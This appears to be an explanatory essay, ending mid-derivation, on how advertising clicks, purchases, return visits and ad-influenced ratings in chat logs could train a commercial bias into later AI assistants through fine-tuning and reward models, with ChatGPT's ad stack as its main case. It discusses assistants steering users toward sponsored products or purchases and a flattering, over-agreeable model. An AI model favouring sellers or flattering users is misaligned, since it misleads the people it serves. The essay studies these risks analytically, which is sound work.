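# How revenue-linked feedback can bias an AI assistant through retraining

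## How conversations with an assistant become training data

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which learn from text how to produce replies. The companies that make them often release new models, trained partly on records of how people used the old ones. Some assistants also earn money inside the conversation, from advertisements, sales or upgrades to a paid plan. A model could therefore learn from users' recorded reactions to favour certain products or sellers, without anyone at the company intending it. No published study appears to have shown this in an assistant that the public uses. Whether it could happen depends first on what conversation data the companies keep and how they use it.

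### From the chat window to the training set

Suppose someone on a free ChatGPT plan asks which carry-on suitcase to buy for a two-week trip. The assistant recommends three. The user asks which is lightest, gets an answer, presses the thumbs-up button under it and leaves.

The company stores the exchange, along with much that the user never typed. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists the features people use, the actions they take, the feedback they submit on an answer, the device, and the dates and times of access. Such stored records of real use are called deployment logs. Companies keep them for different lengths of time. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) set a five-year period for conversations that a user lets the company train on and kept the existing 30 days for the rest. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google deletes saved chats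 after 18 months unless the user picks another period.

The company then filters out the conversations that its own terms exclude and removes or disguises personal details in the rest. Anthropic says in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that it cuts the link between a chat and the user's ID and filters or obfuscates sensitive data. These steps protect privacy but have no obvious effect on commercial content. For example, the brand name of a suitcase is not personal information, so there is no reason for a privacy filter to remove it.

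A person may then read the conversation. Google has human reviewers look at a subset of Gemini chats, judge whether the answers were inaccurate, harmful or of low quality, and write better ones, which it uses to improve its models' responses. So the suitcase exchange might reach the training stage with the user's thumbs-up, a reviewer's verdict, a rewritten answer, or none of these. A developer can also discard the old answer and the reaction to it, and have a newer model answer the user's question. Only the choice of questions then carries over from the log.

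### Fine-tuning, reward models and preference learning

Developers first train a language model on a vast, general collection of text. The model can then continue a passage fluently, but it is an unreliable assistant. Developers next fine-tune it, which means training it further on selected examples, some of which may come from conversations with users.

The simplest form of retraining is supervised fine-tuning. The developer supplies a question and an answer worth imitating, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make each fragment of that answer slightly more probable. Over many thousands of examples, the model picks up their general style as well as their content. If the example answers recommend one brand of suitcase unusually often, the model will tend to do so too, because the procedure doesn't separate the parts of an answer that made it good from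 the parts that were incidental.

Preference learning starts from a judgement between answers instead of a model answer to copy. A rater sees two replies to the same question and picks one. Paid raters can supply such comparisons, and so can users, for example when an assistant shows two drafts side by side. Because nobody can rate every answer a model might give, developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. It takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual assumption links the scores of two answers, A and B, to the chance that a rater prefers A:

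P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen, and if A scores two points higher, it has about an 88 per cent chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A thumbs-up on a single answer involves no comparison, but a developer can train a similar model to predict how likely an answer is to receive one.

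The reward model then scores answers in place of the raters. In reinforcement learning, the assistant answers a great many questions, the reward model scores each answer, and the algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make the kinds of answer that score well more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because unrestrained optimisation tends to produce answers that score highly but read badly. Any pattern the reward model learned from a few recorded reactions, sound or spurious, now affects answers to questions that no rater ever saw.

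Direct preference methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, don't use a separate reward model. The developer trains the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The algorithm raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. This saves a stage of work, but the result is no less dependent on the comparisons, so a slant in the recorded preferences can still reach the assistant.

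### What a log can hold

A thumbs-up is the clearest reaction in a log, but a user has to press a button to leave one. Users leave other traces through ordinary use. The person who asked about suitcases might have regenerated the answer, copied a paragraph, written back to complain, clicked a link, bought one of the three suitcases, or returned the next day with another question.

Any of these can serve as rough evidence that an answer was good or bad, but each has other possible explanations. Someone who regenerates an answer may have found it poor or may just want more options. Someone who copies text may want to add it to a shopping list or mock it in a message. A purchase depends as much on the price and the buyer's bank balance as on the advice, and a return visit may be habit. Follow-up messages carry more detail, but someone has to interpret them. For example, "which is lightest?"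 could mean that the first answer was useful or that it left out the most important detail.

The companies' notices cover much of this list, sometimes in general terms. OpenAI's notice does not name regenerated or copied answers, but the phrase "the actions you take" is broad enough to include both. If someone uses the free plan or Go, a low-cost subscription, OpenAI also records the types of advertisement they view or engage with, and it may receive information from advertisers about what they buy. Google keeps a record of how often someone uses Gemini until they delete their account. When a user adds a product to a Google shopping basket from Gemini, Google saves the basket and order data in Google Wallet, its payments service. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Facebook's revised policy covers prompts, responses, requested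 actions and feedback given to Meta's AI.

A company that collects users' reactions does not necessarily train on them. OpenAI describes using the content that users share to improve its models, and advertising data to improve the quality of the advertisements. Microsoft has used broader language. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman et al., 2025), a Stanford study of six American developers, cites a Microsoft policy that lists people's interactions with advertisements among the material for "AI training", along with data from Bing, MSN and the Copilot assistant. That wording could cover either a chat assistant or a system that only selects advertisements, and it does not specify which the company means.

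### What the developers' terms allow

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT and into Codex, its coding tool, unless they opt out. Opting out applies to new conversations. A user can also keep a single conversation out of training by using a Temporary Chat. If someone who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. The company does not train on the inputs or outputs of business customers, including those who build products on its models through its programming interface, unless the organisation opts in.

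Anthropic, which makes Claude, used to train on consumer chats only if users opted in, but in August 2025 it began using them unless users opted out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic says it does not train on incognito chats, whatever the user's setting. Users who later opt out can stop future use of their data, but it remains in models already trained and in training already under way, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* Anthropic does not train on commercial customers' chats by default, but it makes an exception for ratings. When a business user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the whole related conversation goes to Anthropic, which may keep it for up to five years and train on it (Anthropic, *Is my data used for model training?*). An organisation's account owner can disable the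 rating button.

Google uses saved chats to train its generative models when a setting called Keep activity is on. When it is off, Google does so only if the user sends feedback, in which case it also collects up to the last 24 hours of that person's chats as context. The setting does not affect Google's processing of chats into anonymised data for improving its services. An earlier version of the notice (Google, 2025) described the equivalent setting as on by default for adults. Work and school accounts may fall under separate terms.

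Meta is the least specific of the four. On its page about training data, it says that the information used to develop its AI includes people's interactions with its AI features, and that data labels might show human ratings. The page mentions no opt-out, and King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out in the Meta policies they examined.

They also found that all six developers, the other two being Amazon and Microsoft, appeared to train on consumer chats by default, while typically excluding those of enterprise customers. They worked mostly from policies in force in May 2025, but for Amazon they had to rely on a notice in the chat interface because the written policies didn't cover the question. The current terms of OpenAI and Anthropic still follow this pattern. If business conversations are excluded by default, much of the material a company may reuse probably comes from consumers,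 although none of these companies publishes the proportions. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rating an answer can also make a conversation available for training even if the user has opted out, so rated conversations probably make up a larger share of the reusable log than of ordinary use.

Most of these terms describe what a company may do, and there is less evidence of what companies have done. Some comes from the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data on a form that includes questions about user data. In *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had trained the model on data from people's use of its other products and services, and named ChatGPT and Codex. Conversations with earlier models therefore went into training a later one. OpenAI answered "no" for interactions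 with GPT-6 Astra itself, as one would expect, since the model reached the European market a day after the date on the form. It also reported training GPT-6 Astra on synthetic text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so the newer model can pick up the older models' habits even without any user's conversation.

OpenAI does not state in the form how many conversations it used, at which stage of training, or whether it used the reactions as well as the words. So far, a California law on training data has not produced these details either. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) described the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and generalised. The public knows that developers train on user conversations and that Google trains on its reviewers' corrections, but not whether any of them trains a chat model on clicks,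 purchases or return visits.

Until recently, how conversations become training data would have mattered less for commercial bias, because the best-known assistants carried no advertising. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, in a summary of changes effective in July 2026, still described Claude as ad-free, and Google states that it does not use Gemini chats to show people advertisements. OpenAI, however, announced in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* on 9 February 2026 that it was starting to show advertisements to logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the programme was reaching 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, and the company maintains that they do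 not influence the answers. But Free and Go are consumer plans, so OpenAI may, by default, train its next models on conversations that now have advertisements beneath them.

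## What revenue-linked signals and unintended commercial bias are

An advertisement beneath an answer can change what the user does next, and therefore what the company records. Suppose the person who asked about suitcases sees a sponsored suitcase below the assistant's three suggestions, clicks on it and doesn't return to the chat. The company logs a click, possibly a purchase, and a conversation that stopped early. Without the advertisement, the same answer might have led to a follow-up question and a thumbs-up.

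The click, the purchase and the early ending are revenue-linked signals, which are recorded reactions or outcomes whose value depends partly on monetization. Monetization means any arrangement by which use of the assistant earns money. Because the buyer's behaviour also carries some information about the answer, a developer might want to train on it, and would lose that information by discarding every record affected by monetization.

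### From clicks to thumbs-up

The most direct revenue-linked signals are advertisement clicks, purchases and commissions on sales. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most advertising campaigns in ChatGPT now either pay per click or use bidding optimised for outcomes, and that the tools Pixel and Conversions API have become important for measuring results. Such records can mislead even if every purchase was a good one. For example, if an assistant can record sales only at shops that pay it a commission, its log will show no purchase when a user buys a suitcase it recommended elsewhere.

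Return visits and upgrades to a paid plan are less directly tied to revenue. Companies track them partly because they are plausible evidence that people find the assistant useful. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that this is why it tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and that it expects people whom ChatGPT helps to subscribe. But Anthropic argues in *Claude is a space to think* that even advertisements kept apart from the answers give a company a reason to maximise time spent and return visits, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, because it was explaining why it sells no advertising space, but the argument seems right. On a plan with advertisements, each return visit is also another chance to show one.

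OpenAI tells people who don't want advertisements that they can move to the Plus or Pro plan, or turn advertisements off on the free plan and accept fewer daily messages. Some people may therefore upgrade to avoid advertisements, and a developer who credits those upgrades to the preceding answers would be rewarding answers that didn't cause them. Turning advertisements off distorts usage as a measure of quality, since someone with fewer messages may use the assistant less however good it is.

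Ordinary ratings are the signal least directly linked to revenue. Nobody pays for a thumbs-up, but users give it after seeing the whole screen, so a well-chosen or irritating advertisement may affect their rating. The clearest evidence comes from advertisements written into the answer itself, which Qiu and Mei (2026) review in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. They report that 49 per cent of users in one experiment could not detect such advertisements, and that answers containing them can match or beat ad-free answers on perceived helpfulness. These results may not apply to a labelled box below the answer, but they show that a sincere rating of helpfulness can include a reaction to advertising. A developer would also have less reason to be suspicious of a rating than of a click.

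### A test for commercial bias

Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* describes the problem well in informal terms. An assistant recommends an airline or a hotel chain, and the traveller can't tell whether the company is the best choice or is paying for every mention.

Commercial bias is a tendency to favour or disfavour a seller, product or purchase that the user's interest does not explain. To test for it, imagine that the seller's payments changed while everything relevant to the user stayed the same. If the assistant would then recommend the product more or less often, it has a commercial bias. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence in much the same way, as a difference between two probabilities:

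P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the product, u the user's preferences, c the context of the conversation and π a commercial intervention such as a paid placement. ∅ means no intervention. "Do" means that someone sets the intervention and changes nothing else, rather than comparing cases where it happened to occur with cases where it didn't.

Suppose an assistant recommends one brand of suitcase in 30 of every 100 answers, and would recommend it in 22 if the seller paid nothing. The bias is eight percentage points, which nobody could detect by asking once or twice. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 real shopping questions three times each, and the recommended products often changed between repeats. For 27 to 40 per cent of the questions, depending on the system, the answers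 also differed in whether they called any product "best". Getting a different suitcase on the second attempt is therefore not evidence that a seller paid.

"Everything relevant to the user" includes price, quality and availability. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clear example of a sponsored product that costs more than an otherwise equal one. Real cases are less clear, because a seller that stops advertising may use the savings to lower its prices, which would be a good reason for an assistant to recommend it more often.

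Bias learned in training is also harder to test for than an ordinary paid placement. If a model picked up a preference from last year's logs, cancelling the seller's advertisements today would not remove it. For a proper comparison, the company would collect logs with and without the seller's payments, train a model on each set, and ask both models the same questions. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) defines debiasing as recovering the answer that the system would have given without the sponsor's content, and treats commercial bias as something outside the model's parameters. That definition works for an advertisement inserted while the assistant is answering. But a preference learned from logs is in the parameters, so the same model has no unbiased answer to recover.

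### What "unintended" means

A team can train a commercial bias into an assistant while trying to make it more helpful. Suppose the team measures long-term usefulness by the chance that a user returns within a week. Some users return because the advice was good, and others because an advertisement led them to a bargain. Training reinforces the kinds of answer that came before a return, whatever the reason for it. The measure tracks revenue even though nobody wrote revenue into the objective.

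In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue. Both promises are about the company's aims, so a company could keep them and still choose a measure that happens to rise with revenue.

Some uses of the same data would be deliberate. Wu and Bao suggest that a developer could classify the user's response to an advertisement as acceptance, neutrality or rejection and use the result as a reward in training. An assistant trained this way would learn to place advertisements that people accept, as its developer intended. A bias also stops being unintended once a company has found it and kept using the signal that caused it because doing so makes money. If a team suspects a bias and chooses not to check, the bias is somewhere between intended and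 unintended.

### Other reasons an assistant might favour a brand

The most familiar form of paid influence is product placement inside the answer. *AdSteer* (2026) describes a method for doing this smoothly. When a user looks for herbal supplements for bloating, the system includes a sponsored product, Enzymedica BeanAssist, in a list of recommendations. The operator, meaning the business that runs the assistant, can also instruct it to favor sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites an earlier finding that most of 23 leading models, when softly nudged, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price. It also reports that the best counter-instruction from the user cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, averaged across ten open-source models. A preference learned in training might be harder for users to counter, since there is no instruction to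 override. Other paid influence is open, such as the business-sponsored agents in OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, which people can talk to after clicking an advertisement.

Models can also absorb brand preferences from web text without anyone paying the assistant's developer. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) found that models name many brands in some categories, such as consulting, and few in e-commerce. A famous suitcase maker may be prominent in web text because of decades of advertising. To separate this effect from revenue-linked bias, "the seller's payments" in the test has to mean payments connected with the assistant, such as those for advertisements in it or commissions on its sales.

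Sellers may also try to influence an assistant from outside, for example by rewriting web pages it is likely to read. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which manipulated web content made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a product when asked about cameras. They propose platform security against such outside steering, disclosure for paid advertising, and antitrust enforcement when a platform promotes its own products. All three remedies address deliberate influence, but an unintended bias may have no sponsored passage to label and no attacker to block.

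Flattery is closest to commercial bias in origin, because a model can learn it from users' approval. OpenAI acknowledged that a 2025 update had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and afterwards changed how it used feedback. A flattering assistant praises the suitcase the user already likes, whether or not its maker advertises. The praise would stay the same if the maker's payments changed, so this is not commercial bias, although one model could have both faults.

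### Hard cases

A heavily advertised suitcase may be lighter, cheaper and tougher than its rivals. An assistant that usually recommends it is unbiased if it would do so just as often without the advertiser's payments. If the assistant recommends the suitcase in 60 of 100 answers but would recommend it in only 50 without the payments, the bias is ten percentage points, even though the suitcase deserves to come first. Penalising every advertiser to correct for this would create a bias against advertisers.

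The opposite bias could also arise by accident. Suppose users dislike advertisements and press thumbs-down more often when one appears, and a brand's advertisements appear mainly under answers that mention the brand. A model trained on these ratings could learn to leave the brand out. This would still be commercial bias, even though it would cost the company revenue, because the users objected to the advertisement and may have had nothing against the brand itself. Qiu and Mei cite a similar pattern in AI shopping agents, which penalised products labelled "Sponsored". Those agents could see the label when they chose, but the model in this example would avoid the brand even when no advertisement appeared.

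A model might also make conversations more purchase-oriented without favouring any brand. In Anthropic's example, a user mentions trouble sleeping, and the assistant could either explore stress and habits or look for something to sell. Qiu and Mei describe a tired user whose assistant suggests vitamin deficiencies instead of lifestyle changes. Varying one seller's payments would probably miss this bias, because it need not depend on any single seller. Detecting it requires training the same assistant on logs from a service without monetization and comparing how often each version suggests buying something. An increase would count as bias unless the extra suggestions served the users.

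That last condition is difficult to judge. Some people who can't sleep do need a better mattress, and Qiu and Mei point out that commercial framing and a model's ordinary leanings are hard to tell apart because both work through emphasis and omission. But a general lean towards buying is too important to leave out of the definition. A preference for one suitcase maker would matter mainly in conversations about product and service recommendations, which made up only about 2 per cent of ChatGPT conversations in a 2025 measurement that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite. A general lean towards buying could also affect answers to questions about sleep, tiredness or exercise.

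### The argument in four premises

Wu and Bao gave an early version of the worry. If a developer trains on feedback about answers that contain advertisements, they warned, the model may "forget" that the content was sponsored and go on promoting it. They were concerned with advertisements written into the answer, and they regarded separate ones as largely harmless to the rest of the service. The broader argument also covers separate advertisements, commissions and upgrades, and it has four premises:

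1. Monetization changes what the logs contain. The obvious objection is that ChatGPT's advertisements run on separate systems, so the answer in the log may be exactly what a user without advertisements would have received.

2. Training on those logs turns the change into behaviour. Against this, developers choose and filter what they train on, and any commercial pattern that remains may be too faint to have an effect.

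3. Repeated retraining preserves or enlarges the bias. But each new model also learns from fresh text and paid raters, which could pull it back towards neutral advice.

4. The usual corrections and tests do not reliably remove it. Yet a company knows which conversations carried advertisements, so it could apparently just leave them out.

If monetization changes the logs and training passes the change on, one round of retraining is enough to produce a bias. The claim about repeated retraining is about how long the bias lasts and how large it grows, while the claim about corrections is about whether the company would catch it. Outsiders would struggle to check any of this. As NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out, users without access to the training data or the fine-tuning process cannot audit whether a company has biased its answers towards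 a product. Accidental bias would be no easier for them to detect.

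## Whether separating advertisements from answers keeps revenue out of the logs

Advertisements can change ChatGPT's logs even though OpenAI keeps them away from the model that writes the answers. The first answer in a conversation is probably the same as it would be without them. But the logs also contain the user's reaction and the rest of the conversation, and an advertisement can change both by influencing what the user does.

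### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

According to OpenAI, advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter ChatGPT's responses, and by default the chat model cannot see the advertisements on the user's screen. The company's case for separation also includes the separate systems and the promise not to optimise for time spent. This separation addresses the most obvious worry, that advertisements would directly influence the chat's output. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, said this had always been his biggest concern.

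The advertising system seems to fit these claims. OpenAI's *Engineering* page lists a post of 21 October 2026, *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) described the steps a day later. For the person who wants a suitcase for a two-week trip, the system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It uses these to find roughly matching advertisements. A language model then interprets the chat and proposes candidates, perhaps two suitcases and a travel insurer.

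Each candidate advertisement goes through separate checks for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Other filters apply targeting and policy rules, keep campaigns within their budgets and remove duplicates. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the language model as an orchestrator that runs the auctions, but according to EconoTimes, an auction tool, not the model, determines the placement and price. A final check can drop an advertisement that is inappropriate or arrives too late. The winning advertisement appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction written by a different model.

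The system drops late advertisements instead of delaying the reply, so ChatGPT can evidently finish an answer before anyone knows which advertisement will appear. This supports OpenAI's claim, although a description of the design is weaker evidence than an outside audit.

ChatGPT's answers can affect which advertisements a user sees. When a user has personalisation on, OpenAI may select advertisements using the current chat, including the model's personalised responses. If ChatGPT suggests a hard-shell suitcase, the user may therefore be more likely to see an advertisement for one. OpenAI also tells advertisers that it places advertisements only near chats it considers safe and appropriate, and it keeps them away from personal health, mental health and politics. Advertisements, and any reactions they cause, are therefore more common beside some topics and answers than others.

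### What the separation does not cover

While ChatGPT is answering, separation means that the model's input doesn't include the advertisement. This doesn't guarantee separation when OpenAI later trains a new model, which would require that nothing in the training data depend on an advertisement. The user sees the answer and the advertisement together, so the advertisement can affect the user's feedback on the answer. Similarly, a newspaper can keep its sales staff out of the newsroom and still find that annoying advertisements affected its reader survey.

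OpenAI does not mention training the chat model in its help page about advertisements, the principles it published in January 2026, or the launch announcement it published in February and has since updated. In these documents, it neither promises to keep advertisement clicks, purchases or conversations with sponsored agents out of the chat model's training nor says that it uses them there.

OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* describes using information about purchases and sign-ups to improve advertising, including by matching advertisements better. OpenAI may well use the information only for this, but the description doesn't rule out other uses.

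An explicit exclusion from training would help, but it would have to be broad. A rule against training on advertising data would presumably cover clicks but might not cover a thumbs-down from a user irritated by an advertisement, since the company could reasonably count that as feedback on the answer.

### The user's next message and rating

In one of OpenAI's illustrations, a user asks for Mexican dinner-party recipes and sees a sponsored hot sauce below the answer. Suppose the user then asks whether that brand of sauce would go well with the enchiladas. The chat model's input never included the advertisement, but its second answer will probably discuss the brand. The text of the conversation doesn't show where the user got the name.

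Advertisements appear at moments when they could have this effect. In *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*, OpenAI describes people using ChatGPT to set criteria, understand alternatives and move closer to acting, and offers marketers a place in that process. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes a format that displays several product images while the user waits for ChatGPT to generate a picture. The advertisement disappears when the picture is ready, so a user who then rates the picture has just seen the advertisement.

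How much ratings change has to be inferred. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites an experiment in which users trusted the AI less when a product they had asked for carried an advertising disclosure, because the AI seemed less neutral. However, OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it saw no impact on "consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the advertisements. This is some evidence that advertising had not put people off ChatGPT in general.

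However, the announcement does not specify the metrics, and an average over all users can hide a large change in a few conversations. Suppose advertisements lower the share of answers that get a thumbs-up by five percentage points in shopping conversations, which make up 2 per cent of use. The overall share would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point. The company would have little reason to worry about trust, even though the ratings most relevant to recommending suitcases would have changed considerably.

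OpenAI could block this route by discarding ratings and follow-up messages whenever an advertisement had appeared. It would then lose a lot of consumer data, and the remainder would over-represent topics that carry no advertisements, such as health and politics. It could waste less data by keeping a random group of users free of advertisements and comparing their feedback with that of other users.

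Either approach requires OpenAI to know which chats carried advertisements, and the separation could make this harder. When users delete their ads data, OpenAI removes it from its servers within about 30 days but does not delete their chats. Unless the company keeps another record, it might be unable to tell that an advertisement was on the screen when a user gave a thumbs-down.

### When an advertisement enters the conversation

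A user can also share an advertisement with ChatGPT and ask questions about it, by choosing Ask ChatGPT from the menu on the advertisement. OpenAI says that advertisers do not influence the answers. But the advertisement becomes part of the model's input, and if the ordinary consumer terms apply, OpenAI may train on the conversation unless the user has opted out.

This wouldn't necessarily help the advertiser, since someone might press the button to ask whether a suitcase is overpriced, and ChatGPT might say that it is. Still, a model trained on many such conversations would learn more about brands that advertise than about equally good brands that don't. It's unclear whether the model would come to favor the advertised brands, avoid them, or just be better informed about them.

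OpenAI could probably identify these conversations and leave them out, assuming it records when someone uses the option. Later conversations that draw on them are harder to identify. Clicking or hiding an advertisement adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory, but a conversation about a shared advertisement can inform future chats if the user's settings allow it. An answer about luggage a month later could therefore draw on an advertisement from the earlier chat. To find such answers, the company would have to trace which past conversations each answer had used.

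The sponsored agents that OpenAI announced in September 2026 raise a larger problem. OpenAI had already illustrated the idea in January with an example in which a traveller to Santa Fe sees a sponsored listing for desert cottages and can ask about them in a chat. A business will presumably set up its agent to recommend its own cottages, which is fine if the traveller knows who is paying.

OpenAI states on its help page that when someone messages an advertiser through an advertisement, the advertiser receives those messages but not the person's other chats. The page does not specify whether OpenAI classifies the exchange as a consumer conversation, which it may train on by default, or as a business customer's data, which it does not train on by default. The classification matters because using an agent's replies as examples of good answers would teach the next model to sell.

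This should be the easiest route to block. Every such conversation starts with a click on an advertisement, so OpenAI could keep all of them out of training. It would still have to decide what to do when the traveller goes back to ChatGPT and asks it to plan the rest of the trip around the cottages.

### Who uses which plan

Advertising can also alter the logs without appearing in a conversation, by changing who uses ChatGPT and how much. Free users who turn advertisements off lose some of their daily messages and some tools, such as image generation and deep research. When they reach a limit, OpenAI may show them a banner offering to turn advertisements back on. Heavy users therefore have more reason to accept advertisements than light users. Go subscribers can't turn advertisements off unless they change plans.

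The plans may also give people a different product. In early 2026, Willison noted that OpenAI's pricing page listed different context windows (the amount of text a model can consider at once) of 16K on the free plan, 32K on Go and Plus, and 128K on Pro. The figures may have changed since, but with differences like these, a developer can't measure the effect of advertising just by comparing free users with Pro users. A free user might press thumbs-down because ChatGPT lost track of a long document.

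OpenAI's training terms make the imbalance worse because, by default, they exclude business accounts and Temporary Chats, which carry no advertisements. Many of the ad-free conversations that the company can still reuse come from people who pay for Plus or Pro, and these people probably differ from free users in income, work and what they ask about.

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees advertisements on the free and low-cost plans. Outside research like this can identify which groups' reactions advertising could affect, but only OpenAI can connect exposure to advertisements with the conversations it selects for training.

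In theory, advertising should change the mix of users. Ji and colleagues model a platform without competitors that jointly sets answer quality, the amount of advertising and subscription prices. In their model, advertising can pay for useful service for people who would get none from a subscription-only platform, while users of partly ad-supported and ad-free plans are worse off. They also cite a survey in which some users of AI assistants said they would be less willing to use personalisation if the assistants carried advertising. People who share less about themselves would leave different logs, even if they never saw an advertisement.

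The direction of any resulting bias is hard to guess. Wider access might bring in people who want to repair an old suitcase because they can't afford a new one, which would counteract a bias towards buying. Or people who dislike advertising might leave, and the remaining users would be more open to product suggestions. Filtering individual conversations would not correct either change, because each conversation could be ordinary. OpenAI would have to weight the conversations to match a fixed mix of users, or randomly assign advertisements among users on the same plan to measure how they change the mix.

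### Choosing which model to release

Revenue could also influence a new model through the people who decide which version to release. Suppose OpenAI has two equally helpful candidates, and one mentions products in 5 per cent of its answers and the other in 6 per cent. The advertising system matches advertisements to the conversation, so the second candidate probably creates more openings for a relevant advertisement. A team that tried each candidate on a sample of users and compared revenue would tend to pick the second, even if neither had been trained on clicks. The second model's answers would then fill the next set of logs.

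There is no public evidence that OpenAI chooses chat models this way, though it probably has the data and tools to do so. Tech Rundown, a newsletter, reported that OpenAI bought Statsig in September 2025 for more than $1 billion. Statsig makes tools for A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different users. Its founder was to report to Fidji Simo, who later signed OpenAI's advertising principles. But such tests are routine in large software companies, and OpenAI could use the same tools to keep a random group of users free of advertisements.

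The promise not to optimise for time spent doesn't rule out choosing models by return visits, upgrades or advertising revenue. User tests can also mislead without any advertising, as they did before the over-agreeable GPT-4o update of 2025.

Keeping revenue figures from the people who choose between models would be a partial remedy. OpenAI could go further and have them judge each model only by its results with users who see no advertisements. Even then, a team that looked at upgrades or renewals would be choosing partly by revenue.

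### What other companies and the critics say

Meta has been more open about connecting conversations with advertising. It uses people's interactions with its AI to personalise the advertisements they see, including on Facebook. These advertisements may appear hours after an answer and in another part of the service, so they are less likely to affect the answer's rating than an advertisement directly below it. But they could still lead someone to return and ask the assistant about a product, and the delay would make that question harder to trace to the advertisement.

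In its case against advertisements, published in February 2026, Anthropic went beyond the point about time spent. It also argued that advertising incentives tend to expand once introduced, and that developers do not yet fully understand how the goals they set become a model's behaviour. The second point is more relevant here because it would apply even if a company's intentions never changed. However, avoiding advertisements doesn't keep revenue out of the logs. Anthropic sells subscriptions, and if it preferred models whose users renewed most often, it too would be selecting for revenue.

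OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it widens access by helping pay for better free and low-cost service. The model by Ji and colleagues gives this some support, since it shows that an intermediate cap on advertising can leave consumers better off than either a very strict limit or none. That is a reasonable case for having advertisements, but they could still distort the ratings.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who resigned from OpenAI when the advertisements began, made a different objection in the *New York Times*. She expected the first advertisements to follow the company's principles but worried that later ones might not, because the revenue would give OpenAI strong reasons to override its own rules. OpenAI was earning advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by August 2026, according to EconoTimes. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that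 OpenAI aimed for $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030.

OpenAI responds that some things will not change, above all the independence of ChatGPT's responses. But its position on advertising has already shifted. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. In the February 2026 announcement, OpenAI said that when several advertisers were available, it would first show the one most relevant to the chat. It now says that it also considers how much they bid. This change affects which advertisement a user sees but leaves the promise about answers intact, so it only weakly supports Hitzig's prediction.

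*Advertising Will Change AI*, by dfewer, on the website of the Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC, makes the stronger objection that advertisers become a second customer, and that the developer stops improving the tool for its users and starts shaping the user base for advertisers. That seems overstated for a company that also sells subscriptions and would lose money if users left. Both objections are mainly about a company giving in to pressure, but bias can also arise by accident. OpenAI's staff could turn down every advertiser's request and still train the next model on a thumbs-down that a user gave because of an advertisement.

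## How a reward model can learn a commercial preference from neutral ratings

A thumbs-down caused by an advertisement affects the next model only if training links the rating to something in the answer. A reward model can learn that link without receiving the advertisement as input, because the text of a conversation helps predict whether an advertisement appeared beside it. This can happen even when users rate sincerely and have no stake in any seller.

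### What the reward model learns

Let x be the text of a conversation, including the assistant's answer, and let q(x) be the quality of that answer. Let m be 1 if an advertisement appeared and 0 if it didn't, and let λ (lambda) be the amount by which an advertisement changes the user's reaction. A simple model of the recorded reaction, r, is:

r = q(x) + λm + noise

The noise covers everything else, such as the user's mood, and averages out to zero.

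During training, the reward model receives x and r but not m. If training minimises the squared error of its predictions, the best it can do is predict the average reaction to each text. For a given text, q(x) is fixed, the noise disappears, and m averages out to the share of such conversations that had an advertisement, written P(m=1|x). The score it learns, s(x), is therefore:

s(x) = q(x) + λP(m=1|x)

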